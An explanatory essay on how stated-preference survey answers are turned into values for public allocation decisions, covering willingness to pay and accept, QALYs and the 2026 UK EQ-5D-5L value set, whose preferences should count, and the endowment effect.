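# Whose preferences should guide allocation decisions, and how to draw usable values from inconsistent survey answers

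## How do survey answers become values in an allocation decision?

A stated-preference survey asks people to value goods, or to choose between them, in described and usually hypothetical situations. Governments and health services use such surveys to help decide what to fund when nobody buys or sells the benefits. An interviewer might ask drivers what they would pay for a device that makes a fatal crash slightly less likely. Economists turn the answers into an amount of money for each death prevented, and officials use that amount to compare road schemes. The practice is widespread. The OECD's *Contingent valuation method* cites a 2011 bibliography of just one family of these surveys, with more than 7,500 entries from over 130 countries. But people's answers contradict one another in regular patterns, so the amount a government gets can depend on which question its surveyors ask. Economists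 disagree about how the planner, the public decision-maker who uses the results, should handle these contradictions.

### Goods without a price

Cost-benefit analysis expresses a policy's gains and losses in money, adds them up across people, and compares them. Many of the figures come from markets. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, tells departments to start from market prices. For a power station, these are the cost of the land and engineers and the price the electricity will sell for.

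Clean air has no market price, because nobody can supply it to one house in a street and withhold it from the next. A safer junction lowers the accident risk of everyone who drives through it, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Medical treatment has a price in some countries, but a tax-funded health service provides it free at the point of delivery, so patients' spending doesn't show how much they value it.

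Analysts can sometimes infer a missing value from prices or wages in a related market. Houses near a park sell for more, and dangerous jobs may pay more than safe ones. Economists call this evidence revealed preference. The UK government lets its officials use surveys only where robust evidence of this kind is lacking, because it considers survey answers often biased or inconsistent. But the OECD points out in *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* that wage data cover only people of working age and mainly reflect the risk of immediate accidental death, whereas asbestos kills decades after exposure. Wage data may also fail to separate the risk workers face from the risk they think they face. Purchases also don't show what a landscape is worth to someone who will never visit it.

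A planner could also ignore preferences altogether. In the early 1970s, the UK department responsible for roads valued a death at the output the person would otherwise have produced, so it counted a pensioner's death as costing society nothing. *Michael Jones-Lee and the value of statistical life, health and safety* (Loomes and Sugden, 2022) describes how Jones-Lee, a British economist, argued for asking people about their preferences instead. He reasoned that cost-benefit analysis already uses consumers' preferences to value things they buy, and that the absence of a market only makes those preferences harder to observe. His argument assumes that people have these preferences before anyone asks about them.

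### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to obtain a good or avoid a harm. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for losing a good or bearing a harm. To state both exactly, let *u*(*M*, *Q*) be the person's utility, a number that is higher the more the person prefers a situation, where *M* is income and *Q* the amount of the unpriced good. Suppose a policy would raise the good from *Q*₀ to *Q*₁. WTP is the payment that exactly uses up the improvement:

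*u*(*M* − WTP, *Q*₁) = *u*(*M*, *Q*₀)

WTA is the compensation that makes the lower amount of the good as acceptable as the higher one:

*u*(*M* + WTA, *Q*₀) = *u*(*M*, *Q*₁)

The OECD distinguishes four survey questions: what people would pay to secure an improvement, what they would pay to avoid a deterioration, what they would accept to go without an improvement, and what they would accept to put up with a deterioration. If income and the two levels of the good, *Q*₀ and *Q*₁, are the same throughout, the two willingness-to-pay (WTP) questions have the same answer, and so do the two willingness-to-accept (WTA) questions, because neither equation depends on which level the person started with. Some difference between WTP and WTA is legitimate, since paying leaves a person poorer and compensation leaves them richer, but surveys often record far larger differences than one would expect from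 that alone.

For risks of death, Jones-Lee worked out a version with probabilities. Let *L*(*w*) be the utility of having wealth *w* and surviving the coming period, and *D*(*w*) the utility of having it and dying. If a safety measure cuts the probability of death from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the WTP for it is the amount *v* that satisfies

(1 − *p*₁)*L*(*w* − *v*) + *p*₁*D*(*w* − *v*) = (1 − *p*₀)*L*(*w*) + *p*₀*D*(*w*)

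Each side is an expected utility: the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For a very small change in risk, this gives a rate of exchange between money and risk of

[*L*(*w*) − *D*(*w*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*)*L*′(*w*) + *p* *D*′(*w*)]

The numerator is the utility that survival adds, and the denominator is the expected gain in utility from one more pound. As long as *L* and *D* are smooth curves, a person's WTP for a tiny reduction in risk is practically the same as their WTA for an equally tiny increase. A planner can therefore use one figure both for schemes that make a road slightly safer and for schemes that make it slightly more dangerous.

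### How surveys put the question

The most direct surveys, which economists call contingent valuation, describe a change, explain who would provide it and how people would pay, and then ask for a value. The OECD illustrates the question formats with a survey about improving the landscape around Stonehenge. An open question asks for the most the respondent would pay each year through higher taxes. It yields a number for each person who answers, but many people refuse, say zero or name an enormous sum because they have never had to put a price on such a thing. A payment card makes the task easier by listing amounts, here from nothing to more than £200, but the range listed may influence the answer.

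A referendum question asks people whether they would pay a stated amount, such as £5 a year, and they answer yes or no. Surveyors vary the amount at random between respondents, and the analyst estimates people's maximums from how support falls as the amount rises. If 70% of the people asked about £5 accept it and 40% of those asked about £10 do, then roughly 30% of the population have a maximum between £5 and £10. A large part of the format's appeal is that shoppers face this kind of decision every day, and in 1993 an expert panel for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration endorsed it. However, later comparisons found that yes-or-no questions produced substantially higher values than comparable open questions about the same goods.

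In a choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between two or more options that differ in several respects, such as the size of the risk reduction, the cause of death, how soon the benefit starts and the cost. The analyst doesn't ask them to value the good directly, but uses their choices to estimate how much each feature matters to them. In the simplest statistical model, the appeal of an option is *ar* − *bc*, where *r* is the risk reduction, *c* is the cost, and *a* and *b* are the estimated weights on each. Willingness to pay (WTP) for one unit of risk reduction is then *a* ÷ *b*.

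Health services often ask people to trade one state of health against another rather than against money. Loomes and Sugden describe a study for the UK transport department in which respondents imagined lying in hospital after a road accident. One treatment would certainly leave them with a described injury. The other would restore their normal health if it worked and, in some of the questions, kill them if it failed. Respondents had to find the chance of success, *p*, at which the two treatments seemed equally good. When failure means death, and death is scored 0 and full health 1, expected utility theory gives the injured state a value, called a health-state utility, of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which equals *p*. Someone who would need a 90% chance of success before taking the gamble therefore values the injured state at 0.9.

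Multiplying health-state utilities by time gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A treatment that raises a patient's utility from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years increases their QALYs from six to eight, so if it costs £30,000, the health service pays £15,000 per QALY gained. The service can compare a hip operation with a cancer drug by cost per QALY without putting a money value on health. Comparing either with a road junction requires a money value for the QALY, for which the UK health department again uses surveys.

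### From £20 to a road scheme

Suppose a survey finds that people would pay £20 on average to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Dividing the payment by the change in risk gives

£20 ÷ 0.00001 = £2,000,000

Adding up what a group would pay gives the same figure. If 100,000 people each get that reduction in risk, one fewer of them should die, and together they would pay 100,000 × £20, or £2 million. The OECD does the same calculation with an average answer of $50 and gets $5 million. British officials call the result the value of a prevented fatality. It is a value for small changes in risk spread over many people, and the UK government warns against using it in rescues and emergencies. The name can mislead, because nobody in the survey has said what they would pay to escape certain death or what anyone else's life is worth.

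An invented road scheme costs £15 million and should prevent ten deaths over its lifetime. If we leave out injuries, journey times and the discounting of later benefits, which a real appraisal would include, an average answer of £20 gives benefits of £20 million, and the scheme passes by £5 million. At £15 its benefits would equal its costs, and at £12 it would fail. An £8 difference in the average answer, about a risk that few respondents have ever thought about, is therefore enough to change the result from a clear pass to a clear failure.

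Some decisions would stay the same even if the survey values were much too high. The Road Safety Foundation, in *Saving Lives on Local Roads*, estimates that the Safer Roads Fund, which pays for improvements to some of England's most dangerous local main roads, will prevent 2,700 deaths and serious injuries over 20 years, with benefits 5.3 times its costs. Even if all of that benefit came from preventing casualties, halving the value of preventing each one would leave a ratio of about 2.65. Errors in the survey values do the most harm among the many ordinary schemes whose costs and benefits are nearly equal, and in choices between safety and a quite different use of the money. Officials can use some judgement in these cases because the UK government does not choose projects on benefit-cost ratios alone.

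### What the calculation takes for granted

The step from £20 to £2 million is simple arithmetic, but it is legitimate only if the £20 reports something stable. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, sets out what economists had agreed to assume before the evidence turned against them. They took each person's preferences to be a measure of that person's welfare, and they took those preferences to meet four conditions:

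- Completeness: the person can rank any two options, or finds them equally good. It fails when a respondent simply has no view on whether a slightly safer car is worth £20.
- Consistency: the person's rankings do not contradict one another. It fails when someone prefers a bus to a train, a train to a car, and a car to a bus.
- Context-independence: the ranking does not depend on how the question is put. It fails when someone keeps a €100 prize rather than stake it on an even chance of €250, but picks the gamble when the two are offered side by side as alternative prizes.
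- Revelation in choice: what the person chooses or answers shows what the person prefers. It fails when someone who would gladly pay for a cleaner river says no because they object to higher water bills on principle.

Completeness, consistency and context-independence together make preferences coherent, and the fourth condition connects those preferences to the data. A planner who divides £20 by a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the risk of death assumes all four. Someone who offers £20 for that reduction must then offer about £40 for one twice as large. If they offer £20 again, the implied value of preventing a death drops from £2 million to £1 million, so the value depends on which risk reduction the surveyor chose to ask about.

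Economists could hold these assumptions for a long time because their data rarely tested them. A contradiction in preferences shows up only when the same person, or two groups alike in every relevant way, answer two questions whose answers should agree. Most economic data, as Sugden notes, were highly aggregated. Total sales of car tyres at this year's price cannot show whether any one motorist would contradict himself if asked to value tyres in another way. Stated-preference surveys, by contrast, recorded individuals' answers, and their designers often asked the same person several related questions to check quality.

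The first large British survey on the value of safety, which Jones-Lee and his colleagues ran for the transport department in the early 1980s, produced inconsistent answers. Loomes and Sugden report that one question asked what people would pay for a safety feature in a new car. The driver's yearly risk of death was 10 in 100,000 without the feature. One version cut the risk to 5 in 100,000, and another cut it only to 8. On Jones-Lee's theory, the better version should have been worth at least twice as much. Yet 11% of the sample offered more for the worse version, and another 34% offered the same positive amount for both. After the researchers trimmed extreme answers, the average response implied £1.21 million per death prevented for the larger reduction and £2.21 million for the smaller. The values implied by other questions in the survey differed even more. A question describing 100 fewer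 transport deaths a year implied £7.35 million per death prevented, and one about higher local taxes implied £280,000.

Some of the inconsistency in the answers was harmless. When interviewers went back to 210 of the respondents about a month later, many gave quite different amounts, but the changes seemed to have no consistent direction, and such errors tend to cancel out in a large sample. The contradictions about the size of the risk are more serious because they bias the average in one direction. The department eventually adopted a "consensus" figure of £500,000, in 1987 prices, based on this survey, other studies and some cautious judgement by civil servants.

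Sugden recounts that the kinds of contradiction found in survey answers also appeared in controlled experiments where people made real choices over familiar consumer goods. Many economists had at first blamed the surveys, either for poor design or for asking about payments that nobody would have to make, and researchers ran the experiments to test that explanation.

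## Whose preferences should count?

The drivers in the British road-safety survey valued a risk they ran themselves and imagined paying with their own money. In health care, the people who pay for a treatment are seldom the same group as the people who need it. Taxpayers fund drugs for multiple sclerosis, though few of them will have the disease, and people who have it know things about it that others have to guess. The two groups give different answers, so a health service has to decide whom to ask before it can calculate QALYs.

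Most surveys have asked the public. In *Whom should we ask?*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) searched three databases for arguments about whether to use patients' values or the public's, and found 82 articles containing at least one. From these they drew 16 arguments for patients' values and 19 for the public's. Some appear on both lists; for instance, writers on each side use the fact that people get used to illness as an argument against the other.

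### The case for the public

According to *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017), the main argument for using the public's preferences is that the public pays for the service. Paying gives taxpayers a good claim to decide the health budget's size and priorities, but it doesn't make them good judges of what blindness is like. Patients also pay taxes, so the argument can't justify excluding them. At most, it implies that their preferences should count only in proportion to their numbers.

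A better version of the argument for asking the public treats a health service as insurance. Everyone is a possible patient, and people choose insurance before they know which illness they will get. Healthy people who say what they would give up to avoid deafness or arthritis are in roughly that position, and most of them have no reason yet to favour one disease over another. People born with a condition were never in that position. More seriously, a sensible buyer would want to know what the illnesses were like, but a typical survey gives only a few lines of description. The insurance argument therefore supports asking members of the public only if they know enough about the conditions they are valuing.

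Defenders of public values also say that the public is impartial, whereas patients have a vested interest and might exaggerate their condition to attract funding. The evidence mostly suggests the opposite. Brazier and colleagues report that people with first-hand experience of poor health tend to give it higher values than the public does, and that the gap is much wider when they value their own state. A patient who scores her condition at 0.8 rather than 0.5 makes a cure for it look less valuable, which weakens the case for funding it.

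### The case for patients

Patients know from experience what living in a health state is like. Wolff (2012), whom Helgesson and colleagues quote, finds it ironic that health services rely on the public when it seems "the least authoritative group". Healthy respondents make some predictable mistakes. They concentrate on what an illness takes away and forget the friendships and pleasures it leaves intact. They also picture going blind, which is terrible, rather than the tenth year of being blind. Many illnesses are at their worst when they begin, so a respondent who imagines the first few weeks will underrate the quality of life in the years that follow.

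But a health-state utility compares a state with full health and death, and a patient usually knows only one state. Brazier and colleagues point out that someone who has had lung disease for many years may find full health as hard to imagine as a healthy person finds lung disease. A patient with arthritis and a patient with psoriasis can't tell a planner which condition is worse, because each has lived with only one. Members of the public can rate both conditions on one scale, although they have to guess what each is like.

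The service exists for patients, which is the other argument for using their values, but patients compete with one another for a fixed budget, and using their values changes which of them benefit. Suppose the public scores a condition at 0.5, patients score it at 0.7, and both groups score life after successful treatment at 0.9. A drug that relieves the condition gains 0.4 QALYs a year on the public's values and only 0.2 on the patients'. A drug that gives people an extra year with the condition gains 0.5 on the public's values and 0.7 on the patients'. Using patients' values therefore gives more weight to prolonging life and less to relieving the condition. That shift is right if the 0.7 is accurate, since people who would give up little of their lives for a cure have more to gain from living longer. But if patients say 0.7 because they have lowered their expectations, the service will spend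 too little on relieving their condition.

### Adaptation

Getting used to a condition, which economists and psychologists call adaptation, can take very different forms. Menzel (2002), whom Helgesson and colleagues also quote, describes a former cyclist, now paraplegic, who takes up wheelchair aerobics. Other people become better at using the abilities they still have, or change what they want from life. Some come to think of health differently. Others keep up their spirits by wanting only what they now think they can get.

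A wheelchair user who has learned to get around her city has a better life than she had in the first month after her injury. Her higher score contains information that a healthy respondent lacks, and a planner who ignores it overstates the harm of paraplegia. But when someone has given up hope of leaving the house, his life may be no better than it was, and his score has risen only because he judges it by a lower standard. Psychologists call a change of standard a response shift. It need not involve misery. For example, an 85-year-old may rate her health as excellent, meaning excellent for 85. Brazier and colleagues see no easy way to remove response shifts from the data, and they note that one can also regard them as part of coping, which a survey ought to record.

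People who have recovered from a condition know what it was like but no longer have to adapt to it. Comparing their answers with current patients' answers therefore partly tests whether current patients' high scores come from knowledge alone. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, found that former colostomy patients gave life with a colostomy lower values than current patients did. This suggests that current patients' scores reflect more than knowledge of the condition. But the former patients may have remembered the experience as worse than it was, so the finding doesn't show which group was right.

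Mental illness doesn't fit the usual pattern. Brazier and colleagues cite some evidence that people who have had mental health problems give such states lower values than the public does, although this evidence comes from questions about imagined states. One of the studies they review compared 3,376 patients who had eight conditions with about 3,000 members of the public. Anxiety and depression lowered the patients' ratings by more than the public expected, while pain and limited mobility lowered them by less. Lowered expectations can't easily explain why patients rate depression worse than the public does. Depression may make people see everything more negatively, including their own health, but the simpler explanation is that healthy people underestimate how bad it is. If so, a health service that relies on the public's guesses will tend to undervalue treatments for depression.

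I think a planner should therefore count the skills and new interests that people acquire, but should not let a patient's resignation weaken her claim to treatment. No survey yet reports a utility that separates the effect of these skills and interests from that of resignation.

### Who answers, and about which state

The debate over whether to use patients' or the public's preferences conflates two choices that Brazier and colleagues separate. The first is who answers, and the second is whether they value an imagined health state or the one they are in.

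| | General public | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined states | The usual survey behind official values | Patients value conditions described to them |
| Own current state | Large surveys such as Sweden's | Traditional studies of one disease |

Most research compares the usual public survey with studies of patients valuing their own health. This comparison can't separate the effect of being a patient from the effect of valuing one's own life, because both change at once.

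In Sweden, some 45,000 members of the general public described their own health on a standard questionnaire and then did a time trade-off, a task in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in some other state. Someone who finds eight years in full health as good as ten years in her present state gives that state a utility of 0.8. Researchers then estimated how much each kind of problem lowered the utility, which let them assign a value to every combination of problems on the questionnaire.

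The method reaches few people in the worst health. Only 0.1% of the Swedish sample, fewer than 50 people, reported the most severe level of mobility problems. People who are very ill may be unable to complete the task, and it can be cruel to ask someone with an incurable disease to imagine dying earlier in exchange for full health. If the people who suffer most drop out, the values for severe states will be too high.

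Researchers often call such results experience-based utilities, but Brazier and colleagues object to the name. It comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished decision utility, which people reveal when they choose, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad they feel from moment to moment. Researchers can measure experienced utility by contacting people at random times of day or by asking them to go through the previous day episode by episode. In a time trade-off, by contrast, a person imagines ten more years in her present state, followed by death, and compares this with a shorter life in full health. She knows her present state but has to imagine everything else. Many economists also distrust the moment-to-moment measures, because people give up nothing by saying they feel happy, and one person's "very happy" may be another's "fairly happy".

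Brazier and colleagues suggest keeping the public as judges but telling them more about what patients experience. This addresses the main weakness of the insurance argument and lets the same people compare different diseases. It also gives whoever writes the briefing a lot of influence over the results. A respondent who reads that most wheelchair users return to work will probably give life in a wheelchair a higher score than one who reads that most have learned to expect less.

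### What England, the Netherlands and Sweden chose

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, wants utilities from a representative sample of the UK public. The Dutch authorities also use values from a sample of the Dutch public. Helgesson and colleagues report that Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers the judgements of people who have the condition. English and Swedish officials could therefore calculate different numbers of QALYs for a drug from the same trial.

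In NICE's preferred questionnaire, the EQ-5D, patients answer five questions, on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three possible answers to each question, so it can describe 3⁵, or 243, states of health. The newer one, the EQ-5D-5L, has five possible answers and can describe 5⁵, or 3,125. A formula called a value set, based on the public's survey answers, then turns the state each patient describes into a utility.

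For decades NICE relied on a value set for the three-answer version, estimated from interviews in 1993. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, produced a replacement for England that gave poor health much higher values. The share of health states with a utility below 0, meaning that people judged them worse than death, fell from more than a third in the old set to 5.1% in the new one. NICE declined to use the new set after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the statistical methods.

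The latest attempt has succeeded. Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, report 1,200 interviews in which members of the public valued a selection of 102 states by time trade-off, and they used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the result, according to Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) sets out a plan to apply the new values to evaluations that start after the change, without reopening old decisions just to use them.

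The worst possible state scores −0.567, close to the old −0.594, but the scores of most states in between have changed. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, calculate that the average across all states has risen from 0.137 to 0.322. The old average was so low partly because the old formula subtracted an extra 0.269 whenever a patient had an extreme problem of any kind, and 211 of the 243 states include one.

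Higher scores for poor health make some treatments more cost-effective and others less. Suppose a condition's score rises from 0.5 on the old values to 0.65 on the new, while the score for a milder form rises from 0.8 to 0.85. A drug that turns the condition into its milder form used to gain 0.3 QALYs a year and now gains 0.2. If it costs £7,500 a year, its cost per QALY rises from £25,000 to £37,500. Another drug costs £15,000 and gives patients one more year with the condition. Its gain rises from 0.5 to 0.65 QALYs, so its cost per QALY falls from £30,000 to about £23,000. NICE now normally looks for a cost of no more than £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so the new values could lead it to reject the first drug and accept the second, when the old values would have led it to do the opposite.

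Biz and colleagues found the same pattern when they recalculated 39 NICE decisions. For 17 cancer treatments, the median cost per QALY fell by 12%. For 11 decisions on treatments that relieve other conditions, such as migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis, without lengthening life, the median QALY gain shrank by 37% and the median cost per QALY rose by 59%. A rise of that size would take a treatment from £20,000 per QALY to nearly £32,000. The cost per QALY fell in seven of the remaining 11 decisions, which were on non-cancer treatments that lengthen life.

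NICE accepts that the change may disadvantage some disabled people, including people with multiple sclerosis, but it doesn't expect them to lose much access to treatment. The QALY gains in the affected group are mostly very small, so a modest price cut can offset the change. The industry association, however, reviewed 71 past appraisals and concluded that patients could lose access to some medicines, though its members stand to lose from price cuts.

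OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from a health economics research organisation, notes that anxiety, depression and usual activities now carry more weight relative to the other problems, and mobility and self-care less. The British public's views on illness may have changed since 1993, but the questionnaire and the interview method changed too, and nobody has established how much of the difference each accounts for. Treatment for some patients with psoriasis may therefore be harder to justify partly because of the change in survey methods.

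### Consumers and citizens

When NICE asks the public, respondents imagine being ill themselves and say how much of their own life they would give up to be well. OHE contrasts this with surveys that ask how the health service should divide its resources. In those surveys, many people would rather improve the quality of life of patients near death than extend their lives, whereas the new value set tends to favour treatments that prolong life. The two results are consistent, because someone can want as much time as possible for herself and still think a shared budget should go first to relieving pain.

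This difference weakens the argument that the public should decide because it pays. Taxpayers have authority over how the service spends the common fund, but the time trade-off does not measure their views on that. NICE accounts for such judgements separately, by multiplying the QALYs from treatments for the most severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. It has defended this extra weight by appealing to what the public thinks is fair, but OHE's research suggests that the current weights match public opinion poorly.

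In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the American philosopher Mark Sagoff made famous the general distinction between people as consumers, who ask what they want for themselves, and as citizens, who ask what the community ought to do. Sagoff had told his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few of them had been there or expected to go if it stayed wild, and many more said they would visit the resort. Yet nearly all of them opposed building it, whereas an analyst who added up what they would pay for holidays would have recommended it.

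Sagoff concluded that cost-benefit analysis can't settle such questions, because a citizen's view is a claim about what is right, which should be assessed by the reasons for it. How much its supporters would pay is irrelevant, just as a judge doesn't decide a case by asking which side would pay more to win. His critics can reply that opposing a ski resort cost the students nothing. Citizens might hold some principles less firmly if they had to pay for each of them, and a government with a limited budget needs to know which ones they would keep.

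Stated-preference surveys often leave unclear the role in which respondents should answer. A question about paying £5 more in tax to improve the landscape around Stonehenge resembles a referendum. One respondent says yes because she drives past every week and would enjoy the view. Another says yes because he thinks a country should look after its monuments, although he never goes there. The analyst treats both answers as measures of personal benefit, and may exclude a third respondent who refuses on principle to put a price on heritage.

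Planners would do better to decide whether to address people as consumers or as citizens before they write the question. The consumer role suits questions about benefits to the person answering, such as a safer car or a less painful treatment, while the citizen role suits questions about who should come first. Sugden prefers to address people as consumers, but other researchers ask them, as citizens, to divide a public budget.

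### Individuals and households

Respondents who answer as consumers may be answering for their household rather than for themselves, so the wording of a question can double the estimated benefit. Suppose a region has a million adults living in 500,000 households, and people say on average that they would pay £20 a year for cleaner rivers. The benefit is £20 million a year if they were speaking for themselves, but £10 million if they were thinking of the household's water bill.

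Economists have often assumed that a household behaves as if it had one set of preferences, in which case either partner could answer for both. Bateman and Munro (2009) tested this in *Household versus individual valuation*, with a choice experiment on reducing health risks from food. They interviewed one randomly chosen partner in some couples and both partners together in others. The values from the two kinds of interview differed significantly, so a planner can't treat them as interchangeable.

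Whether to interview partners together or separately depends on the survey's purpose. Partners who answer together can correct each other about what they can afford, and they are less likely to promise the same £20 twice. But the joint answer may mostly reflect the views of whoever earns more or argues harder. When the payment is a shared bill for a shared benefit, such as cleaner tap water, a joint interview fits the decision better. When the benefit is a lower risk to one person's health, that person should also have the chance to answer alone. Children can't answer in either case, so surveys have to rely on what their parents would pay to protect them.

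### Things a person will never use

Some people would pay to protect a whale or a forest they never expect to see. The American economist John Krutilla drew attention to what economists now call existence value in *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967). It can outweigh every other benefit, because a few thousand people may visit a remote coast while a hundred million households care about it a little. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, economists working for the state asked households across the United States what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The median answer was about $30, which implied a total of $2.8 billion.

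The case for counting these amounts follows from Jones-Lee's point that a missing market only makes a preference harder to observe. Someone who would give up $30 to keep a coast clean cares about it enough to go without something else, but an analysis that counts only fishermen and tourists treats her loss from pollution as zero.

Sympathy for other people needs more care, as the economist Paul Milgrom argued in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993). Suppose Anna would pay £30 to keep a wood that she walks in, and saving it would cost her £35 in tax. Ben never goes there, but he wishes Anna well and says he would pay £10 for her to keep it. Adding the two answers gives £40, which appears to justify saving the wood even though Anna would be £5 worse off, an outcome Ben would not want for her. His £10 reflects her pleasure but not her tax bill. If he instead cares about the wood itself, whatever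 Anna thinks of it, his £10 is a separate benefit and belongs in the total.

Moral disapproval raises a harder problem. Some people would pay to stop their neighbours from practising a different religion, and a planner who counts every concern about things that don't affect the respondent would have to count that too. Few economists would accept this, so they need a criterion other than willingness to pay for deciding which concerns to include. Adding up payments also gives a rich person's concern for whales more weight than a poor person's.

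A planner should count existence value when people care about the thing itself and would give something up for it. The planner should leave out sympathy with users whose benefits are already in the total. The belief that nobody has a right to fell the wood belongs in the political debate about whether to allow felling. Surveyors therefore need to ask why people would pay as well as how much, since any of these motives could lead someone to offer the same £10.

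## Why do people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it?

Planners can ask people what they would pay to keep a local wood or what they would accept to lose it, and people usually name much larger amounts for losing it. This happens with trivial goods too. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported experiments in which they gave coffee mugs to some participants and let others buy them. The median owner wanted $7.12 to part with a mug, while the median non-owner would pay only $2.87 (Charles-Cadogan, 2026, *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*). Economists call this pattern the endowment effect.

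### The gap that standard theory allows

If people have coherent preferences, the definitions of WTP and WTA imply an exact relation between them:

WTA at income *M* = WTP at income *M* + WTA

To see why, suppose someone receives extra income equal to her WTA but has only the lower amount of the good. By the definition of WTA, she finds this exactly as good as her old income with the higher amount. Paying the extra income for the improvement would therefore leave her neither better nor worse off, so her WTA equals her WTP at the higher income.

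On this theory, the whole gap comes from that difference in income, and it is usually tiny. Take a woman with an income of £30,000 who would pay £100 a year to keep the wood. If her WTP rises in proportion to her income, her WTA is £100.33. The American economist Robert Willig showed in 1976 that gaps of this kind are small for most price changes. His approximation is

WTA − WTP ≈ *ηV*² ÷ *M*

where *V* is the benefit in money and *η* is the percentage by which demand for the good rises when income rises by 1%. With *η* = 1, *V* = £100 and *M* = £30,000, the gap is 33p.

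Michael Hanemann, another American economist, showed in 1991 that this reassurance may not apply to public goods. When a policy changes the amount of a good rather than its price, *η* ÷ *σ* replaces *η*, where *σ* measures how easily the things money buys can substitute for the good. A household that loses one of several similar parks can use another, so *σ* is high and the gap stays small. Money can't buy a substitute for eyesight, so a person may refuse any sum to lose hers, even though the most she could pay to save it is everything she has.

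Hanemann's argument is more convincing for losses that would transform someone's life than for modest payments. If the woman who would pay £100 for the wood demanded £328 to give it up, the exact relation implies that she would pay £328 to keep it if her income were £30,328. A rise of about 1% in her income would more than triple her WTP, and she would spend £228 of the extra £328 on a single wood. Even if the wood were hard to replace, with *σ* at only 0.1, Willig's approximation would give a gap of just over £3.

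### The measured gap

Researchers find far larger gaps than this. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tuncel and Hammitt, 2014) pooled studies that had measured both amounts for the same good. It found that WTA was on average 3.28 times WTP, with ratios of 5.09 for health and safety and 6.23 for environmental goods, as cited in *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services* (Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues, 2020). The gap was smaller when people had experience of valuing the good, through real markets or repeated trials. It was also smaller in more recent studies, only partly because the kind of study researchers do has changed.

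Health care seems to produce smaller gaps. Rotteveel and colleagues reviewed 13 papers, whose ratios of WTA to WTP ranged from 0.60, where people would accept less than they would pay, to 4.01. They obtained the respondents' original answers for six of these papers and estimated an overall ratio of 1.86 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 2.28). They excluded anyone who answered zero because their method could not handle zeros. About 10% of the sample reported a WTP of zero but not a WTA of zero, and excluding these people probably makes the gap look smaller than it was.

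Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, measured the gap in 4,000 American adults, using lottery tickets and real payments. One ticket gave an even chance of winning about $10 or nothing, so its expected value, the average payout over many plays, was $5. Respondents did two tasks in separate parts of the survey, in random order. In one, they owned the ticket and chose between keeping it and selling it at each price on a list. In the other, they started with money and chose whether to buy the ticket. On average, people wanted 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and would pay 68% to buy it.

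Individual answers varied widely around these averages. Of the respondents, 58% demanded more than they would pay, 12% gave the same amount for both, and 30% demanded less. The ratio of each person's WTA to their WTP had a mean of 2.07 but a median of only 1.18, because a minority had very large gaps. A planner who multiplied everyone's WTP by an average ratio would therefore misjudge most people's WTA.

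### Loss aversion

The most common explanation among economists is loss aversion. People judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, which is often what they already have, and they give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. An owner who sells a mug loses it, whereas a non-owner who doesn't buy one only misses a gain, so the owner demands more than the non-owner would pay.

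A simple version of the theory gives a formula for the gap. Let *G* be what the mug would be worth in pounds if gains and losses counted equally, and let *λ* be the weight on a loss relative to a gain. A buyer gains the mug and loses the price, so the most she would pay satisfies

*G* − *λ* × WTP = 0, which gives WTP = *G* ÷ *λ*

A seller gains the price and loses the mug, so the least she would accept satisfies

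WTA − *λG* = 0, which gives WTA = *λG*

Dividing one by the other gives

WTA ÷ WTP = *λ*²

If the mug is worth £5 and *λ* is 1.5, a buyer would pay £3.33 and a seller would want £7.50, a ratio of 2.25. An average ratio of 3.28 requires a *λ* of about 1.8, and the environmental ratio of 6.23 requires about 2.5. This version assumes that people feel the money they spend as a loss. If buyers have already set the money aside for spending, they would pay the full £5, and the ratio would be *λ* rather than *λ*².

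If *λ* is fixed, the formula gives the same ratio for a mug and a forest, and for a novice and an experienced trader. Charles-Cadogan proposes a model in which *λ* changes with the size of the transaction and can move towards 1 as trades become more familiar or more like market trades. This would fit the smaller gaps that Tuncel and Hammitt found among experienced people, but the model is a mathematical argument that still needs support from measurements of *λ*.

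Loss aversion also affects how people gamble, so the explanation can be tested. Someone who feels losses strongly should turn down an even chance of winning or losing $10 and also show a large gap between WTA and WTP. Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion in three ways in their surveys. One measure used a series of choices tailored to each respondent, and another used the largest loss people would risk for a fixed gain. Neither was clearly related to the gap. The third used the sure amount that people found as good as an even chance of winning or losing a given sum, and on that measure more loss-averse people had *smaller* gaps.

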